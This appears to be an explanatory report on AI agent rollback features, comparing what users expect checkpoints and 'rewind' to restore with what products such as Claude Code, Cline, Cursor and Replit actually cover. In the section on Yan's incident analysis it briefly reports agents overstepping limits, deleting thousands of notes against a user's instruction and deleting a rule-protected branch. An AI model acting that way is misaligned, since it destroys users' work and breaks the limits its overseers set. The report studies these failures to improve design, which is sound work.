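# What users think AI agent undo and checkpoint features can reverse, and what they do reverse

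## What undo means when software acts on your behalf

Undo reverses a recent change and returns a document to its earlier state. Most people know it from text editors, which keep a list of changes in order. Each press of the undo key reverses the newest change on the list, so deleted words come back and typed words disappear. Undo is dependable in an editor because one program holds the document, makes every change to it and keeps the list. The reversal doesn't depend on any other machine, and usually nobody else has read the text in the meantime.

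Even in a text editor, undo has limits. The undo list usually doesn't include scrolling or selecting text. Pressing undo after printing a page doesn't change the printed copy, but this doesn't confuse writers because they can see that the paper is outside the editor.

AI agents now come with a command that looks much like ordinary undo. Products label it rewind, restore, revert or undo. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running commands or calling online services. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) reserve the word "agent" for systems that carry out plans of several steps with observable side effects, which excludes a chatbot that only answers questions. People do need to reverse what agents do. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 enterprise survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's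 action. The figure does not distinguish pressing a button from spending a week on repairs.

### From one program to many

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a form of undo partway between a text editor's and an agent's. Its prototype was meant to give the administrators of an e-mail server the kind of undo that word processors have. The software first rolled the entire server, from operating system to mailboxes, back to a moment before the mistake. The administrator then repaired whatever had gone wrong, and the software replayed the mail deliveries and user actions it had logged since that moment.

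Brown and Patterson controlled everything on the machine, but they could not undo what people had already seen. If a repair corrects a spam filter, for example, a message that somebody read yesterday may be missing from the mailbox after replay. The server is then in the correct state, but the reader still remembers the message, so the prototype put a note in the mailbox that apologised and explained the discrepancy.

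Rejected mail raised a harder problem. When a badly configured server refuses a message, the sender gets a failure notice and may act on it, perhaps by telephoning instead. Once the final notice had gone out, the prototype would not deliver the message on replay, because it could not detect how the sender had responded. Brown and Patterson therefore delayed the final notice, typically for four hours, and sent a provisional one immediately. During those hours an administrator could fix the mistake and the message would still arrive. Their undo worked only until someone outside the system could rely on the result.

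The maker of an agent usually controls little besides the harness, the software around the model that runs its tools, stores its state and offers features such as rewind. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. When the model calls for an edit to a file on the user's laptop, the harness can copy the file first. When the model calls for an email to a customer, the message goes to mail servers that belong to other companies, and the customer soon reads it. Both actions appear in the same chat window.

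### Checkpoints and their boundaries

The terms "checkpoint" and "rollback" predate agents and come from research on computer systems that crash in the middle of long jobs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of selected state, and a rollback is a return to it. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues treat everything that cannot roll back as the "outside world". Their examples are a printer, which cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover cash it has dispensed.

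Crash recovery, however, had a more modest aim than an undo button. Engineers didn't need to get back cash that had been paid out before a crash, but they worried that the restarted system might have no record of the payment. Elnozahy and colleagues therefore require the system to make sure, before it sends anything out, that it can recover the state from which it did so. A person who presses rewind because the agent made a mistake wants the payment never to have happened. The technique behind rewind is much the same, but it was never designed to reverse a payment.

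Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems that offer checkpoints for agents and wrote down a general model of them. The agent system consists of several parts that each hold state: the conversation, the project files, a running program, perhaps a second agent that helps the first. Call the set of all these parts P. A checkpoint records the parts in some subset K. That subset is the recovery boundary, the set of things a checkpoint captures and a rollback therefore restores. Everything beyond the agent system, such as mailboxes, payment systems and remote databases, is the outside world, W. A rollback then produces this mixture:

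*the parts in K as the checkpoint recorded them, plus the parts outside K in whatever state they happen to be, plus W as it is now*

Restoring a checkpoint does not change W, even when the checkpoint covers every part of the agent system (K equals P). The checkpoint has worked as intended, but the user now sees the agent system's past state alongside the present state of W, a combination that may never have existed before.

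An external effect is a change the agent made outside the recovery boundary, so what counts as external depends on the checkpoint. Wu and colleagues sort the systems they studied by what a rollback mainly restores: the agent's own records, such as the conversation and task progress; the files in the agent's project; or an entire computing environment with its running programs. An edit to a project file is external if the checkpoint saves only the conversation, but not if it saves the project.

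The conversation is the easiest part to rewind. As Zhai and colleagues point out, an agent's context is just data, and the harness can always truncate it. Ke (2026), in *Quine*, criticizes ordinary rollback for tying this record too closely to the files, commands and messages, when people may well want to undo the effects of a failed attempt and keep what the agent learned from it. Rewinding only the conversation also causes problems. If the agent emailed a customer, the email disappears from the history on screen but stays in the customer's inbox.

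### Restoration and compensation

"Undo" can mean either restoration or compensation. Restoration brings back exactly the earlier state, as when a student deletes a paragraph, presses undo, and gets the same text back. Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it.

The standard everyday example of compensation comes from a database paper, *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990), in which a customer returns goods to a shop. The shop cancels the sale and, depending on its policy, gives a full refund or store credit. The original sale may also have led the shop to order new stock from its supplier and add the customer to its mailing list, and someone has to decide whether to reverse those as well. Compensation as the paper defines it guarantees a consistent state, in which the books balance, but not the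 state that would have existed had the customer never bought anything.

Database designers turned to compensation because some jobs run too long to block other work until they finish. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of smaller transactions. If the sequence stops partway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the part already done. An agent that books a flight, then a hotel, then a car is in a similar position. But each compensating step, such as a refund, is an operation in its own right. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that such a step needs its own permissions, can fail, and may not reverse every consequence outside the system.

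Zhai and colleagues turn the distinction into a classification of everything an agent can do:

- Idempotent actions, in their usage, change nothing in the world: reading a file, querying a database.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as when the agent sets a flag and then unsets it.
- Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. Their examples are an email followed by a correction and a ticket cancelled for a fee.
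- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. They name a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

They conclude from this that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can avoid the cost of making up for it, and that after a conflicting irreversible action, no algorithm can fully satisfy the user. The proof only unpacks the definitions, but the practical point still holds. A more capable model does not make a delivered email easier to withdraw, though different tools might help, such as a mail service that waits before sending.

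The classes are less fixed than they look in the list. The same delete command is reversible if someone kept a copy of the file and irreversible if nobody did. A settled payment becomes compensable if the payee is willing to send the money back. *Remediation*, Vanlightly's essay on what happens after agents go wrong, makes a more useful distinction. Nobody can unread an email, but much other damage can be repaired if somebody set up the backup, log or stored versions before the agent acted. Whether an action is reversible therefore often depends on preparations that the user watching the agent may be unable to see.

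### Beliefs about actions and beliefs about features

A mental model is a person's idea of how something works. People use it to predict what a control will do, and it can serve them well for years even if it is simplified or wrong.

Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things*, describes a refrigerator with one thermostat and one cooling unit but two dials, marked "freezer" and "refrigerator". One dial set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, but the labels would lead anyone to think that each dial set the temperature of its own compartment. Norman found the temperature almost impossible to regulate. His e-mail example is closer to agents. Messages seem to be on the device because people see and handle them there, but they may be stored on machines far away. Believing they are on the device does no harm until the connection drops, and then that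 belief doesn't explain why saving has stopped working. A chat window with a rewind button similarly suggests that everything the agent did is in the window and that the button undoes it.

Users make two kinds of mistakes about undo that are easy to confuse. They can be wrong about whether an action is reversible, such as sending an email, or about whether a particular feature, such as a rewind button, covers that action. Someone can be right about either and wrong about the other. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026), a study of public reports about recovery in agent software, opens with a user of the coding agent Kilo Code who pressed revert and found that it had undone the main agent's edits but not those of the sub-agents it had given parts of the job. That user was presumably right that software can reverse edits to files, but was surprised by which edits the command covered.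 Conversely, a person may know that rewind affects only local files, yet give up on a deleted cloud document that is still in a trash folder.

Undo can also cover too much. A user of Aider, another coding agent in Hapuarachchi's study, ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own work that they had not yet saved to history. The more common worry with agents is an overestimate of coverage, where users believe that a rollback restores more than lies within its recovery boundary.

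*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), an analysis of public incident reports about coding agents, uses the term "perceived control contract" for the boundary a person relies on when letting an agent proceed without asking again. People piece this boundary together from sources such as enforced rules, written instructions, on-screen labels and the agent's past behaviour, and they tend to treat it as a single boundary even though the sources differ greatly in strength. In one of Yan's cases, a user kept safety rules in a project subfolder, as the product's documentation allowed. By design, the rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool, but the user could not see this limit. The agent edited files by another route, so the rules never loaded, and a corrupted file reached the backups.

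The two kinds of mistake call for different remedies. General knowledge about e-mail corrects a false belief about e-mail, but it does little to correct a false belief about a button, because each product's makers decide what its buttons cover, and a button with the same label may cover something different in another product. Yan therefore asks that recovery screens separate restoring the conversation from restoring the project files or any outside system. Researchers who want to measure these beliefs face the same ambiguity, because one respondent may answer a question such as "Can this be undone?" about the action and another may answer it about the feature.

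### Seven steps and a rewind

Consider a developer at a small software company who asks an agent to retire an old subscription plan. The agent works for some minutes and does the following:

1. It edits a source file in the project, removing the plan from the program.
2. It deletes a folder of old templates with a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system.
3. It pushes a branch, which means that it copies a separate line of changes from the laptop to the shared server where colleagues can fetch it. It does this with Git, the system most programmers use to keep the history of their code.
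4. It changes a table in the company's customer database, moving subscribers from the old plan to a new one.
5. It emails a customer to announce the move.
6. It deletes the old price list from the company's cloud storage through an API, the interface by which one program gives orders to another.
7. It pays an outstanding invoice from the designer who made the old plan's web page.

The developer then notices that the agent has retired the wrong plan and presses the "rewind" button next to the original request. The conversation returns to the point before the work began, and the seven later entries disappear from the window.

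By then a colleague may have fetched the branch, and the customer may have read the email and replied. Which of the seven changes did the button reverse? For the others, is there another way to restore the earlier state or at least make up for the change? Who has to act, and how long do they have? How much of this did the developer expect the button to handle when they pressed it?

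## What users say they expect a rollback to restore

No published study appears to have shown people the seven changes, asked which of them "rewind" will reverse, and compared the answers with what the product does. The available evidence is indirect and consists of bug reports in which users wrote what they had expected, one analysis of public incidents, and a few laboratory studies of related questions. Some users have said in their own words that they expected a rollback to restore files, but the common claim that people also expect it to take back messages and database writes is an inference.

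### Expectations written in bug reports

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and bug reports on its public forum include a section headed "Expected Behavior". In *Deleted files are not restored when reverting a prompt*, a user of a June 2025 version described asking the agent for a reorganisation that involved deleting files, then reverting it. The revert restored the earlier contents of the edited files but did not bring back the deleted ones. The user wrote that all changes made by the prompt, including deletions, "should be fully reversible".

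The user almost certainly did not mean "all changes" to include emails or payments, although the phrase literally covers them. Their example is a request to move some functions into a new folder and remove the old files, and their next line asks for deleted files to return to their exact location and content. So the report is good evidence that one person expected a revert to restore deleted project files, but poor evidence about anything outside the project.

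"Should" is also ambiguous, because it can express a prediction or a demand. Someone who already suspects that a feature is patchy may still write that it should work. This user had probably counted on it, since they complained that recovering files by hand cancels out the convenience of reverting. But people fill in these forms after they have been disappointed, and are trying to persuade the maker that the behaviour is a bug.

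A second report, *"Undo all" does not bring back deleted files* (2025), describes a narrower expectation, limited to files. The user who filed it asked Cursor to delete a file, clicked "Undo all", and expected the button to return "all the files to their previous state".

The most damaging version of the belief appears in *Lost dozens of files*. An agent ran a command that moved an application's code to another folder, and restoring a checkpoint then deleted the moved files without returning them to their original folder. The poster warned that this was dangerous for solo developers who rely on checkpoints instead of Git. Using checkpoints as the only copy of a project is stronger evidence of a belief than a sentence in a form, because a person who is wrong could lose the project. However, the poster was speaking for a group and didn't say how large it was.

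The first person to reply was surprised. They said they would "never, never, ever" treat checkpoints as a substitute for Git, and compared doing so to relying on a text document's undo for the whole life of a project. They supposed some people might do it, but the idea had never occurred to them. The two users had nearly opposite ideas of what the same product's checkpoints were for.

All three complaints are about project files. So are the Aider and Kilo Code cases that Hapuarachchi describes, in which the undo command worked as designed but the user still lost something.

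### Thirty breakdowns of control

Yan looked for such mismatches more systematically in the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). Yan collected 1,161 problem reports that users had posted publicly on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and had a script rank them by signs of a consequential action, a stated expectation and an attempt to intervene or recover. Yan then screened 106 of them and reconstructed 30 episodes, following each from what the person expected to how they recovered.

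For each episode, Yan compared the limits the person was counting on (the "perceived control contract") with what the software enforced, as far as public evidence could show. Most of the expectations had some basis. In 12 episodes the person was relying on documented or displayed product behaviour, in five on a control they had configured, in five on an instruction they had written, and in one on the agent's past behaviour. In the other seven, the person stated an expectation without giving a basis for it. People almost never said which of these the software itself would enforce.

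Yan sorted the mismatches into four kinds:

- In 17 episodes a control existed and worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it.
- In five, the person treated a written instruction as if software enforced it. One Gemini CLI user told the agent to leave recent notes alone and show a list before deleting anything, and the agent deleted thousands of current notes.
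- In another five, the person did not know that the agent or tool could do something at all, such as putting their sign-in email address into the project's history.
- In three, the person understood the control correctly and it failed. Gemini CLI listed 14 blocking rules as active, and the agent still deleted a branch that the rules protected.

Most of the 17 episodes concern permissions, rule files and similar controls rather than undo. Yan places only five of the 30 episodes at the recovery stage, where the boundary fails in a feature that resumes work, restores a checkpoint or displays history. All five are among the 17, which fits the idea that people misjudge recovery features because they cannot see what those features cover.

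However, there are only five episodes, and all of them come from the desktop version of Codex. Two share a bug in how the program read its saved records, for which the developers later merged a fix. Those two fit poorly in a category for controls that worked as built. The recovery problems that Yan describes in detail concern resumed tasks and displayed histories. In none of them did a user expect a rollback to recall a message or restore a database.

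One Codex user understood that rolling back their conversation had not undone the agent's work. After an unexpected shutdown, they had resumed their session and finished the work, but two restarts later the newer conversation was gone and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a "Continue" button. They did not press it because replaying the old step might repeat work that had already had real effects.

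Yan also coded when people noticed that something was wrong. Nobody described noticing before the action began. In nine episodes the person noticed during the action, in five afterwards but before it had further effects, and in 16 only once damage had occurred. People in that last group may not learn what a rollback covers until they need one.

The zero may reflect how Yan selected episodes. Yan included only those with real consequences, so a user who saw the danger in time and cancelled would rarely have qualified. The other counts also describe only this collection and cannot be turned into rates, because Yan deliberately chose well-documented cases. Yan also worked alone and did not do the planned second round of coding to check for consistency. Yan left 510 of the 608 reports that the script marked as promising unread, and was still finding new kinds of technical fault in each new batch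 of 30 when the reading stopped.

### Who files a report

People file bug reports when a feature gives them less than they expected, so the reports leave out other users. Better coding of the reports would not solve this deeper problem. A user who expected little and got little has nothing to report. A user who is mistaken about what undo reverses also has nothing to report if they have never pressed the button, or if they pressed it, assumed it had recalled an email, and never asked the recipient.

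In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) compared how often people complain about agent failures with how many users have experienced them. They sorted complaints found among 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 kinds of failure, such as ignoring an instruction or running on without making progress. They then gave 73 experienced users short scenarios of these failures and asked whether each had happened to them. The ranking by number of complaints was unrelated to the ranking by experience, with a correlation of 0.031, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Each participant judged only five kinds of failure, so each estimate is based on 14 to 17 people, and some of the mismatch may be noise. Mittal and colleagues treat the Reddit posts as a guide to which failures exist, not to how common they are.

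The study didn't measure beliefs about rollback, because its categories cover how agents behave and not what undo features restore. Before seeing any scenarios, participants tried to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and only about half described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it. An open question such as "What do you expect rewind to do?" might also miss expectations that users don't think to mention. Asking about the email, the database and the payment separately would probably work better.

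Yan points out that people who file reports on coding agents also tend to be experienced developers, many of whom have other ways to recover. One of Mittal and colleagues' participants, whose agent had gone beyond its task, used Git to inspect the changes and then discard them all. Developers like this can be wrong about what the rewind button does without losing work. Yan hypothesizes that users of consumer and workplace agents will have a harder time because those products show less of their workings.

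### What students wanted before an email went out

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) found that students insisted on seeing an agent's email before it was sent. The students would have had less reason to insist if they believed the email could be taken back. All 20 participants were computer science undergraduates at one American university. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can edit files, run commands and send messages. Each student completed five tasks and, after each one, rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

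| Task | Wanted the agent to ask first | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder of documents | 2.85 | 3.90 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 4.65 | 3.10 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 2.50 | 3.95 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 2.55 | 3.85 |
| Check which files are ready to submit | 2.40 | 3.80 |

The email task differed from each of the others by far more than chance would explain. In their written comments, all 20 students objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking for confirmation, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should review it before a final step like sending.

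The students behaved as if they knew that a sent email is final, which is the best evidence that users understand this about messages. If people like them overestimate a rewind button, they are probably wrong about what the button covers, not about how email works. Knowing how email works should also help them avoid that mistake, because a person who stops to think about a sent message can work out that a button in a chat window won't retrieve it. Users may know less about changes to a remote database, which most people never see happen, but nobody has tested that comparison.

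Pochampally and colleagues never asked whether the students thought an email could be recalled, so the students' wish to approve emails may not show that they believed emails were final. A student might want to check a message to a professor even with a dependable recall button, because the professor might read it within a minute, or out of ordinary care about wording.

Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Every student did the tasks in the same order, so practice and novelty could have affected the ratings. The email task also differed from the submission check in several ways, including who would see the result and what kind of action it was. The researchers had labelled both tasks irreversible, but in the submission check the agent only identified the right file and looked for missing materials, and the student could verify the answer before acting on it. The comparison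 therefore can't show that irreversibility by itself raised the demand for approval. The students were also reacting to a version of OpenClaw that sent emails without showing them first, which may have strengthened their objections. However, they knew that the message was going to a test account, and Pochampally and colleagues suspect that they would have objected more strongly if the stakes had been real.

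In the schedule task, OpenClaw saved the schedule as a new file, and eight of the 20 students wrote that this had surprised them. So some people don't know what the agent has changed, and they can hardly judge whether a rollback would reverse it. The developer who retired the wrong subscription plan may have no view about the deleted price list because they never noticed step 6.

### The nearest experiment

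In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) came close to asking users directly what they expect a rollback to restore. They had 37 people, mostly students and researchers, supervise an agent in a set of simulated applications. Each person used both an ordinary chat beside a view of the screen and TaskVM, an interface that added checkpoints, a rollback control and labels on actions that could not be reversed. In one task, the agent sent a contact a message saying that the weekly meeting had moved to Thursday. The experimenter then asked the participant to undo it, and the right outcome was a notice that this was impossible.

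That set-up is nearly ideal, except that Yang and colleagues do not report asking participants, just before they try, what they think will happen to the message.

Yang and colleagues did test understanding in other tasks, where something in the applications changed while the agent was working. Participants answered three questions about what the agent had done, what its current goal was and which limits applied, then rated their confidence in the three answers together. With the chat interface, average confidence was 70.8%, but only nine of 20 sets of answers (45.0%) were completely correct. With TaskVM, average confidence was 70.4%, and 57.1% of sets were completely correct. They call the gap between confidence and accuracy overconfidence.

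The size of that gap depends on the scoring. A participant who got two of the three questions right was counted as wrong, while the confidence rating covered all three together. Scored question by question, the chat users were right 73.3% of the time, which is very close to their confidence. If they took the rating to mean "how much of this will I get right?", they judged themselves well. The samples are also small, and only eight people answered such questions under both interfaces. The result is weak evidence that people misjudge the state of an agent's work, and it doesn't show what they think undo restores.

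In a later part of the study, fourteen participants returned to try tasks of their own with a live model. One of them used the session only to send colleagues a series of messages about rescheduling a budget review. Asked for improvements, this person wanted the system to set a checkpoint at every step, "so I can roll back at any time" (Yang and colleagues' translation from Chinese). Nobody asked what they expected a rollback to do about messages already sent. They may have believed that it would unsend them. They may equally have wanted to return to an earlier point in the plan and send corrections, which is roughly what TaskVM's rollback tries to do with messages.

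Studies of beginners make it plausible that users hold a mistaken belief about messages, but don't show that they do. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who had never used an agent try two commercial ones, Operator and Manus, on everyday jobs such as planning a holiday and making slides. The participants' mental models often didn't match what the agents could do. Some participants broke a job into small steps because they thought the agent needed that, and the agent then treated the first step as the whole task. Others were surprised by how much the agent did from a short request.

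Operator also had a "Take Over" button, which let the user temporarily control the agent's browser. During the slide task, Operator asked people to use it to sign in to a website and then hand control back. One participant thought Operator was asking them to make the slides themselves, and complained that the agent was "throwing the job back". The participant had inferred the button's purpose from its label and when it appeared, and got it wrong. Users could misread "rewind" in the same way, and a later section discusses how product wording contributes to such mistakes. But Shome and colleagues did not test undo, and their participants were making plans and slides, not sending emails or changing databases.

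The evidence that users commonly expect a rollback to reverse messages and database writes is therefore circumstantial. Some users expect a revert to cover every change to their files. Products often hide what their controls cover, and beginners misread unfamiliar buttons. Some people may plausibly extend their expectation about files to messages and databases. It is unknown how many do, and the students' reaction to the email is a reason not to assume that most do.

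### Expecting too little

Users also give up on things they could get back. The user who had wrongly expected "Undo all" to restore a deleted file wrote as though the file was gone. Someone on the forum agreed that the button had a problem but said that checkpoints, a separate feature, "should still work". The original post had not mentioned checkpoints, so its author may have overlooked a feature that would have helped.

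Similarly, the poster in the thread about the moved application code believed that Cursor's timeline, which keeps earlier versions of a file, was useless to them because it is available only for open files and theirs no longer existed. They were right about the restriction, but someone replied that creating an empty file with the old name in the old location makes the timeline for that location available.

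Yan's collection includes a case in which some Codex users resumed an interrupted task and saw the displayed history jump back to an older point. Their later work seemed to have vanished, but it was still in a transcript on their disks. They risked redoing finished work. The product had no supported way to repair a history that was already stuck, so users who wanted theirs back had to edit the saved files by hand.

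An incomplete tutorial, like a misleading screen, can give users the wrong idea of what a tool does. Two of the returning participants in Yang and colleagues' study asked for features that TaskVM already had but its tutorial had not covered.

No one has counted how often users underestimate what a rollback can restore, either. Bug reports are an even worse guide to underestimates than to overestimates. Users can tell that something went wrong when a rollback fails, but those who give up on a recoverable file think it is gone, so they have no reason to report that it could have been saved.

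## What coding-agent checkpoints save and restore

Most coding agents save checkpoints automatically, so the developer who retired the wrong plan probably had one to return to. Whether the developer could recover the edited source file and the deleted templates from it depends on what triggers a checkpoint, what the harness copies, how long it keeps the copy and what a restore puts back, all of which vary by product.

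### From the trigger to the restore

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code makes a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt. Kiro, an Amazon Web Services code editor with a built-in agent, does the same, according to its *Checkpoints and rewind*. Cline, an agent that works inside a code editor, saves more often. Its *Checkpoints* describes a snapshot after every tool use, whether the tool edited a file or ran a command.

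All seven steps in the developer's case followed from one prompt, so with one checkpoint per prompt, the developer could return only to the point before step 1. A Cline user could also return to the point between the edit and the deletion. Replit, a website where people build and host apps, tends to place its checkpoints further apart. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, its agent makes them at points such as when it finishes a feature or just before it tries to fix a critical error. Going back to the last checkpoint may discard good work along with the mistake.

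Some agents, including Gemini CLI (according to Google's *Checkpointing*) and the general-purpose agent Hermes, make no checkpoints until the user turns the feature on. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that Hermes leaves it off by default because most users never run the rollback command and the copies take up a good deal of disk space over time. With the feature on, Hermes makes a checkpoint before editing a file or running any command on a list of destructive commands, such as `rm`, which deletes files, and `mv`, which moves them. It makes at most one checkpoint per folder in each turn of the conversation.

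Claude Code backs up a file only when one of its editing tools is about to change it. Anthropic lists three such tools in a guide for programmers who build their own agents on Claude Code. Shell commands change files without going through these tools, so Claude Code makes no backup before they run. But if an editing tool has already changed a file in the main conversation, a backup of that file exists, and a rewind can also reverse what a shell command did to it.

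Other harnesses copy the whole project, usually into a shadow Git repository, which is a second Git history kept separate from the programmer's own. The harness records the state of the project folder there and can later restore it. Because it copies the folder instead of tracking individual edits, it captures changes made by an editing tool, a shell command or the user. Cline works this way, and its snapshots include files that the project's own Git does not track.

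Shadow repositories can also omit files. The one for Docker's agent skips files that the programmer has told Git to ignore, as well as new files larger than 2 MiB. Hermes skips files over 10 MB and folders with more than 50,000 files. These limits keep the copies small, but ignored and large files often contain data that exists nowhere else.

In August, GitHub (2026) announced that the `/rewind` command in Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, no longer needed Git and would restore the files Copilot had changed while preserving later edits. Before that, according to GitHub's June documentation, a rewind returned the entire workspace to an earlier snapshot. It reversed the user's own edits and the effects of shell commands, and it deleted any file created since the snapshot.

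A user who correctly learned how the feature worked in June could therefore be wrong about it by September. Rereading the documentation might not have helped, because GitHub's page on rolling back changes that month described the new behaviour but still included the old warning that a rewind reverts everything in the workspace, including changes made by shell commands.

Copies do not last forever:

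- Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. A rewind after that can fail with the message "No files were restored".
- Hermes keeps 20 checkpoints per project and 500 MB in total, and by default it clears out projects that it has not touched for seven days.
- Cline's checkpoints survive closing the editor, and Wu and colleagues found no default limit on how long it keeps them.
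- Cursor's also survive a restart, but deleting a chat deletes its checkpoints, according to a reply in the forum thread *Checkpoint storage question*.

A restore can remove messages and newly created files as well as revert edits. In Copilot CLI, it returns the changed files to their state before the chosen prompt and removes all later messages from the conversation. It also discards the saved changes from the abandoned turns, reports how many files it restored, and puts the old prompt back in the input box for editing. In Claude Code, restoring files also deletes any that the agent created with its editing tools after the checkpoint.

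People sometimes pick the wrong checkpoint, so it helps if they can reverse the restore itself. Hermes takes a snapshot of the current state before each rollback. Replit lets users roll forward to a later checkpoint. After a restore, Copilot CLI keeps only the points before the one the user chose.

### Three recovery boundaries

LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save only the agent's own records, which Wu and colleagues call framework state. In LangGraph, the programmer lays out the agent's work as a graph of steps. According to LangChain, which makes LangGraph, the toolkit saves a checkpoint after each round of steps. The checkpoint holds messages, intermediate results and the list of steps still to run, but no project files. When a program resumes from a checkpoint, LangGraph keeps the earlier results and reruns everything after it. LangChain warns that this includes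 requests to outside services, so a resumed agent may repeat an action that already took effect. CrewAI by default saves a checkpoint after each finished task, and a resumed agent skips the tasks that the checkpoint lists as complete. These checkpoints are mainly for resuming long jobs after a crash. If the developer's agent had relied only on them, a restore would not have reversed the edit or the deletion.

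Checkpoints in Cline, Hermes, Claude Code and Gemini CLI restore workspace files and usually some or all of the conversation. They generally leave out running programs, software installed elsewhere on the computer and files outside the project folder. If the agent starts a web server and then edits the server's settings file, a restore reverts the file, but the server may keep running with the settings it has already loaded.

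The broadest checkpoints save an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk, memory and running programs. E2B rents these machines to agent developers and calls them sandboxes. Taking a snapshot briefly pauses the sandbox and saves its disk and memory. To roll back, the developer's program starts a new sandbox from the snapshot, while the original keeps running. E2B doesn't take snapshots automatically, so the developer has to program the agent's software to take one before a risky step.

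Wu and colleagues also write the mixture that a rollback produces as a formula, which looks like this in slightly simpler notation:

X = ( (sᵢ)ᵢ∈K ⊕ (ρⱼ)ⱼ∉K , W(t) )

X is the state from which the agent continues, K is again the recovery boundary, and t is the moment of the rollback. Each part i in K returns to its saved state, sᵢ. Each part j outside K ends up in some state ρⱼ that the checkpoint does not control. For example, a file may stay as it is, while a program that crashed may restart from scratch. The sign ⊕ joins the two groups, and W(t) is the outside world at time t.

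A Claude Code checkpoint saves the developer's source file and conversation. It doesn't save the templates folder, even though the folder is part of the project, so the folder stays deleted after a restore. A checkpoint that covered more of the project would have saved it. The customer database and the sent email are outside the project, and the checkpoint doesn't cover them either.

### How often something is missing

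Wu and colleagues then measured how often rollbacks leave a gap. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems (LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B), for a total of 1,735 executions. Of the 347 tasks, 241 were command-line jobs such as software engineering and system configuration. The other 106 involved operating-system commands, database queries and a simulated household. After each task finished, they restored one of its checkpoints, chosen at random, with the system's own mechanism and examined the result.

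In 67.2% of executions, the checkpoint had left out some internal state that later work depended on, and that state came back in a different version from the one it had when the system made the checkpoint. The average hides large differences:

| System | What a rollback mainly restores | Executions with needed state left out (of 347) |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Framework records | 328 |
| LangGraph | Framework records | 300 |
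| Cline | Workspace files | 284 |
| Hermes | Workspace files | 254 |
| E2B | Whole virtual machine | 0 |

Without E2B the figure would be 84%, so the 67.2% partly reflects which systems Wu and colleagues chose. They also warn against using the counts to rank the systems, because the systems save checkpoints at different moments. The figure also doesn't measure how many users are disappointed by a rollback. A person normally chooses a checkpoint for a reason, and may not care about a missing piece that the researchers counted because it could have changed the task's outcome. Still, the figure makes it hard to defend the assumption that a checkpoint holds everything the agent was working with.

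Only 2.3% of executions (40) had an unrecorded external effect, meaning that a change outside the boundary survived the rollback but the agent's record of it disappeared. Wu and colleagues attribute the low figure to the tasks. Most of them dealt with local files, databases or simulated settings, and few made lasting changes through an outside service.

The definition is also narrow, as it excludes an email that stays in the agent's record after a rollback, even if the user wanted to unsend it. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows entirely from payments, messages and changes to online resources, and forced a failure between the action and the checkpoint. Recovery then repeated or skipped the action in more than 90% of them. This isn't an everyday rate either, because they interrupted each workflow at the worst possible moment, but it shows how much the 2.3% depends on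 what the agent was doing.

### Six products compared

Cursor's checkpoints are the hardest to describe accurately. In 2025 Cursor described them as local snapshots, separate from Git, that cover the agent's changes but not manual edits. In spring 2026, somebody answering for Cursor in the forum thread *Cursor 3* wrote that checkpoints still worked the same way and would roll back "all file changes" to the time of the prompt. Around the same time, Cursor support acknowledged in the thread *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* that a revert did not fully cover changes by subagents. A user who read only the first thread could reasonably have expected a revert to undo those changes too.

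The table compares Cursor with five other products, mostly from their makers' own documents.

| Product | When it saves | What a restore can cover | File changes by shell commands | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Each prompt | Files changed with its editing tools; conversation | Not covered, with rare exceptions | Skips linked files and most subagent edits |
| Copilot CLI | Each prompt | Files Copilot changed; conversation | Covered until August 2026, unclear since | Skips files over 10 MB, files edited since, and turns that changed more than 500 files |
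| Cline | Each tool use | All project files; conversation | Covered | Can slow down on very large projects |
| Kiro (editor) | Each prompt | Files changed with its editing tools; conversation | Not covered | Overwrites later manual edits to the files it restores |
| Cursor | Each prompt that leads to code changes | The agent's file changes | Not specified | Incomplete for subagents |
| Replit | Milestones | All project files, packages and settings; conversation; development database if selected | Covered | Leaves out the production database |

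Replit's checkpoints are unusual because they include the contents of a connected database. Someone who learned about agents on Replit could reasonably believe that a rollback can restore deleted database records, but a rollback in Claude Code cannot.

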